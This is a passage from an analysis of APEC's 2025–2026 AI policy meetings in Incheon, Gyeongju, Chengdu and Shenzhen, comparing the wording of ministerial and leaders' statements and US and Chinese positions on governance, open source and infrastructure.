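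Chinese Taipei combined several of these approaches. Huang said that AI should be trustworthy, inclusive and guided by democratic values, and that the government aligned its policy with the Hiroshima and OECD principles. It offered researchers and small companies shared computing power and language data, and allowed supervised trials in sensitive fields such as transport and finance. Huang said the island relies on undersea cables and satellites, so it was building a backup network from satellites, mobile systems and fibre. 黃 and colleagues, who were part of the minister's delegation, give these speeches more space than most.

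### What business asked for

In a letter to Bae on 23 July, before officials had finished the statement, the APEC Business Advisory Council (2025) cited a forecast that electricity demand from AI data centres would more than quadruple by 2030. It asked governments to compare expected demand with energy capacity, set targets for low-emission power and grid upgrades, and invest in better cooling and more efficient chips. It also proposed that members share computing power across borders, a proposal similar to Vietnam's.

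On regulation, the council wanted a "middle way" between strict control and none. It said members should make their rules interoperable, so that companies that comply in one economy do not have to start again in the next, and keep them consistent with emerging global regulation. It also recommended supervised trials and voluntary standards written with industry. These recommendations differ from Kratsios's rejection of global governance. Ministers adopted a general phrase on energy efficiency but did not take up interoperable AI rules.

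The Pacific Economic Cooperation Council, a policy network with observer status at APEC, asked more specifically for standardised tests for invented answers, harmful content, bias and vulnerability to attack, as well as common norms (PECC, 2025). Its co-chairs, the former Chinese ambassador Zhan Yongxin and the American economist Richard Cantor, both endorsed joint testing, though they were not representing their governments.

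### Did the United States and China agree?

MSIT claimed that the leading AI powers had agreed on "AI policy directions" in the statement. The United States and China both accepted the text, and their officials had been working on it with other members since February, according to Asia Business Daily. The table compares the statement with what each of the two governments said in Incheon.

| Subject | United States | China | Joint statement |
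|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | Gains in manufacturing, health, education and energy | More AI in manufacturing, health and education | Calls for secure and responsible adoption |
| Infrastructure | Faster permits for data centres | More networks and computing hubs | Recommends upgrades |
| Open source | Support for open-weight models | An international cooperation initiative | Silent |
| Governance | Local rules; no global governance | Joint work on AI governance | No position on global AI rules |
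| Supply | American packages for partners; advanced technology kept from adversaries | No position recorded | Silent on AI exports and export controls |

The United States and China overlap in the first two rows, but nearly every government in Incheon wanted more AI in its economy and better networks to run it on. Agreement on those goals is weak evidence about the relationship between the two countries.

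The statement does not address the issues of governance and supply on which U.S. and Chinese interests conflict. The United States wanted other countries to build their systems on its technology, while keeping the most advanced parts from its adversaries. China could hardly endorse that in a joint text. The United States would not have accepted a call for global AI rules, given what Kratsios said the next day. The drafting record is too sparse to show whether either country proposed such language.

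APEC's statement does not mention open source, even though both governments favoured it. China's industry minister, Li Lecheng, later said that the 2026 meeting was the first to raise the subject to ministerial level in APEC, according to 中国电子报 (2026). The 2025 statement may have omitted it because the two countries compete in this field too. Kratsios said that the best open models might set industry standards, and each government presumably hopes that those models will be its own.

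MSIT's claim is therefore true only if "directions" means wider use of AI, better networks and more training. Neither government had to change its position on who should write the rules and who should supply the technology. Kratsios told the Forum a day later that progress did not lie in "global governance and technocratic control". CCPIT's *China-APEC seek even tighter technology ties* (2026) reports that Li was still calling for joint standards and rulemaking among APEC members in July 2026.

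## The APEC AI Initiative and the Chengdu meeting that followed

Korea had already drafted its AI Initiative when ministers commended it in Incheon. The Korean foreign ministry showed the draft to officials from TELWG and DESG on 29 July 2025, six days before the ministerial, and planned to spend the months until October on consultation, redrafting and events.

According to 黃 and colleagues' summary of the presentation, Korea's vision was a sustainable, innovative and inclusive future driven by AI. It had three aims: to use AI innovation for growth within and across economies, to help every economy take part through targeted training, and to promote AI through resource-efficient technology and resilient infrastructure.

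To reach these aims, Korea proposed three "ABC Goals":

- Goal A was strategic direction. Each economy would assess how ready it was for AI and what effects AI might have, consult widely and exchange policies with the others.
- Goal B was capacity at all levels. It covered "responsible AI" in the public sector, adoption by companies, retraining for workers, and basic AI literacy and trust among consumers.
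- Goal C was investment in infrastructure. Korea wanted to welcome a statement by the APEC Business Advisory Council on sustainable investment, collect examples of how governments support energy infrastructure, and bring investors and officials together.

Korea suggested that existing APEC groups track and report progress on the Initiative, and did not ask for a new body to run it. This avoided an argument over a new institution and who would pay for it. In the discussion that followed, officials proposed that TELWG and DESG include the Initiative's implementation, along with quantitative indicators, in their regular reports.

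### What the leaders adopted

The leaders adopted the Initiative in Gyeongju on 1 November, to run from 2026 to 2030. The published text (APEC, 2025) keeps the three aims and three goals, but much of the wording is different.

The title of Goal A no longer includes the words "Strategic Orientation", though the description below it still does. The assessments became "voluntary economy-level AI readiness and impact reviews", which each economy would use to choose its own priorities. The leaders also included a paragraph on secure and reliable adoption, with the "balanced and human-centered" approach to work and education that ministers had endorsed in Incheon.

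Goal B still covers the public sector, companies, workers and consumers. But the leaders don't specify "responsible" AI when they say they want to "accelerate the adoption of AI in the public sector". They use the word only once, when they encourage the public to learn about the responsible use of AI. They also added regional cooperation on training, including projects that draw on local knowledge, culture and languages. In Incheon, Vietnam and the Philippines had both asked for help with local languages or data.

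The title of Goal C changed from "Sustainable and Robust AI Infrastructure" to "Resilient AI Infrastructure". Korea had proposed welcoming the business council's statement, but the leaders only "note" the council's work. A sentence on upgrading networks efficiently, close to the one from Incheon, replaced the plan to collect examples of government support for energy infrastructure. The leaders do name data centres, power sources and grids, which the ministers had not. They also encourage companies to use AI to predict and manage demand for electricity.

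"Inclusive", part of Korea's original vision, does not appear in the adopted text, and "sustainable" appears once, to describe investment. Neither word appears in the ministers' statement from Chengdu the following year. Some members probably objected to the words, though the texts do not show which members. A translation error might explain one missing "inclusive" in Incheon, but hardly its absence from three texts in a row.

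The Initiative is entirely voluntary. In it, APEC leaders acknowledge "different approaches" to AI policy and promise to respect "flexible implementation". They propose no common rules for AI and no testing of models. Taiwan News noted that the declarations from Gyeongju did not mention AI regulation.

They did set up regular reporting, which the Incheon statement lacked. TELWG and DESG are to review progress at their annual joint meeting and hold a final review in 2030. DESG also reports on the Initiative to senior officials in its annual report on AIDER. But the quantitative indicators officials discussed in July are missing, so a review can list workshops and national programmes without showing whether more people or companies in the region can use AI well.

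The Initiative has no budget either. The only new institution it mentions is an Asia-Pacific AI Center for training, innovation and information sharing, which Korea decided to establish as host. The leaders "acknowledge" that decision and specify that Korea will fund and operate the centre. The centre is easier to start because no other member has to contribute, but its future depends on one government's budget.

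### The second ministerial, in Chengdu

China chaired the second Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting in Chengdu on 23 July 2026, under its industry minister, Li Lecheng. The ministers adopted the Chengdu Statement, whose 18 paragraphs name no participant except Li (APEC, 2026). *让人工智能促进共同繁荣* (2026), a Xinhua report by 周 and 李, quotes officials from Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and a Microsoft vice president. Neither document names an American official, whereas Kratsios had been one of the most visible guests in Incheon.

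In Chengdu, the ministers refer to the "commitments" of the 2025 meeting and say that the AI Initiative guides their work. Most of the Incheon statement is too weakly worded to be called a commitment. The first heading in Chengdu is "universal and meaningful" connectivity, a phrase that was dropped from a heading in Incheon.

| Subject | Incheon, 2025 | Chengdu, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data flows | A promise to continue cooperating, under safety and trust | The same promise, under connectivity |
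| Open source | Not mentioned | Encouragement for secure open-source projects |
| Skills | Digital skills and lifelong learning | AI literacy, including for policymakers |
| Online fraud | Part of "a range of digital threats" | "Deep concern" about scams |
| Employment | A balanced, human-centred approach | Vocational training, but no passage on employment |
| Energy | Efficient upgrades to digital infrastructure | Investment in energy infrastructure |
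| Women | Named in the title of an older plan | Not mentioned |

The Chengdu ministers repeated the promise on data nearly word for word. It now comes at the end of a paragraph on infrastructure, which gives it a slightly more commercial setting, but members still promise only to continue what they were already doing.

Officials went a little further the next day, 24 July, at a High-Level Forum on AI that China hosted in Chengdu. APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026) says members will work to facilitate "cross-border data flows, which are critical to AI development". The ministers had not used the word "cross-border" or linked data flows to AI. The Forum's statement also doesn't say which restrictions any member would lift, so a government could still keep its present rules.

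### What was new in Chengdu

Open source is the clearest addition. 周 and 李 repeat as fact the industry ministry's claim that the subject had never reached APEC's ministers before. The absence of open source from Incheon is consistent with that claim but doesn't show whether earlier APEC meetings addressed it.

The ministers agreed on fairly cautious language. They note the role of "trusted open-source approaches" and encourage members to support projects with "strong security assurance", while respecting data protection and intellectual property. China had promoted open source in Incheon and Kratsios had backed open-weight models, so both governments could support this. Because of the qualifications, a government can still keep a rival country's models out of its ministries by saying they are not secure enough to count as trusted.

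To improve AI literacy, ministers want to teach the public about AI and help policymakers understand it well enough to promote its responsible development. They suggest training and technical assistance, and encourage members to share AI-related knowledge and technologies "on mutually acceptable terms". Vietnam had asked in Incheon for technology transfer, but this condition lets suppliers refuse or charge more than a poorer member can pay.

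Small companies also get more attention than before. Ministers encourage support for affordable products that are easy to deploy. Singapore's Tan Kiat How told the meeting that many small firms do not know how to use AI to change the way they work, so Singapore had written AI handbooks for specific industries.

Ministers also encourage "locally tailored" AI products. CADE's *APEC adopts regional AI agenda focused on connectivity, skills, and trusted AI* describes these as tools that support regional languages, but the Chengdu Statement does not mention languages. The limited commitment on languages comes from the AI Initiative.

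Supply-chain resilience is also new, but it is only one of several subjects on which members might voluntarily share good practice, such as technical standards and the protection of children online. The list does not address export controls or access to chips, which were among the hardest supply questions between the United States and China.

Ministers wrote most forcefully about fraud, which the 2025 statement had barely covered. They expressed "deep concern" that scams threaten people's money and erode trust in digital systems. They also named the "deliberate misuse of AI" as a risk and encouraged industry to "enhance accountability", but did not say to whom companies should answer or for what. Misuse is still only part of safety, which also covers harm from AI systems that fail or act against their users' intentions.

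Xinhua's *APEC ministerial meeting adopts Chengdu Statement on digital technologies, AI* (2026) calls the result an "action framework" for the coming years, but the statement's wording doesn't support that description very well. Eleven of the twelve paragraphs under its five main headings use "encourage". In the other, on scams and misuse, ministers "call on" members to promote innovation that addresses these risks. The ministers set no deadlines and offer no money.

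### Bae's three predictions

In Incheon, Bae predicted regular high-level talks, joint research and work on standards, Asia Business Daily reported. By late 2026, the strongest evidence was for the regular talks. Ministers met again within a year, and in Chengdu they said they looked forward to meeting in Vietnam in 2027. Members at the High-Level Forum also committed to holding AI policy dialogues at DESG's plenary meetings, so officials can discuss AI regularly between ministerial meetings.

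Each host still has to decide whether to hold a ministerial meeting, because the series is not a permanent body. In its release on the Gyeongju summit, APEC (2025) listed Mexico as host for 2028 and Singapore for 2030, but no host for 2029. The series could lapse again, as it did after Kuala Lumpur, if a future host preferred another subject. The AI Initiative makes this a bit less likely, because the working groups have to report on AI every year until 2030 whether or not the ministers meet.

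There is less evidence of joint research. In the Initiative, leaders say they will "foster research collaboration", but only "where appropriate", and they name no project. The Chengdu ministers do not mention joint research. Members may have started projects that ministers saw no need to list, and Korea's new centre could host some. But neither of the two main texts since Incheon sets out a programme for the joint research Bae predicted.

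On standards, the Chengdu ministers go no further than sharing good practice and noting existing APEC projects on interoperability. China wanted to go further, and Wei Wei, head of the industry ministry's science and technology department, told 周 and 李 that it would work with APEC members on mutual recognition of standards and joint monitoring of AI risks. Mutual recognition would mean that one economy accepts another's standards or tests, which could save companies from repeating tests. That would be close to what Bae predicted, but it is one ministry's plan, and the other members did not endorse it in the statement.

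China was also building an AI institution outside APEC. Xi Jinping had proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in closing remarks at Gyeongju, according to Taiwan News. Shortly before the Chengdu meeting, governments signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. If China can pursue common rules through this organization with countries that want them, it has less reason to press for them in APEC, where the United States can block any sentence.

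### What happened to AIDER

The main digital texts that followed Incheon contain no clear successor to AIDER's work programme. The AI Initiative, the Chengdu Statement and the High-Level Forum's statement all describe members as still implementing the roadmap.

In practice, the roadmap still seems to serve as a framework for reporting, which was already much of its use. The Initiative requires DESG to include AI in its annual AIDER report, so the reports should continue for several more years. The Initiative also sets out a five-year plan for one part of the roadmap's agenda. Digital trade is another part, and in APEC's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026), leaders meeting in November welcomed a framework for cooperation on it from 2027 to 2030. The framework overlaps with AIDER in subject, but the leaders do not present it as a replacement.

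TELWG, whose future had been in doubt in Incheon, also continued. In July 2026 the ministers commended its work and asked it to look for further uses of AI.

### The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen

The leaders met in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November 2026 and adopted a declaration whose English title appears in Xinhua's *2026 APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook* (2026). They used much of the ministers' work without crediting them. In the section on innovation, the leaders express appreciation for the AI Initiative and list the same three risks that the Chengdu ministers had named: data breaches, online scams and the deliberate misuse of AI. They also promise more cooperation on cross-border data flows, a phrase that appears in neither ministerial statement.

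But that section, the leaders' own passage on technology, does not mention the Chengdu meeting or open source, which China had raised to ministerial level. It mentions AI only in the Initiative's name and among the risks, and otherwise refers to "digital and emerging technologies". A year earlier, the leaders had named AI in the second paragraph of the Gyeongju Declaration (APEC, 2025).

They used the same general phrase in a separate statement on jobs, also adopted in Shenzhen (APEC, 2026). Its closest reference to the ministerials is the leaders' welcome of the "APEC Digital Weeks" of recent years. The 2026 ministerial was part of such a programme, as the title of APEC's *Digital Weeks, including Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting (DMM)* shows.

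The jobs statement also returns to support for workers, which the Incheon ministers had raised and the Chengdu ministers had mostly left out. The leaders support retraining, vocational courses and the use of technology to match people with vacancies. They write "We will protect the rights of workers", a firmer promise than either ministerial statement contains, but do not specify which rights or how. They gave the follow-up to APEC's Human Resource Development Working Group, which is to work with other APEC groups and report through the senior officials.
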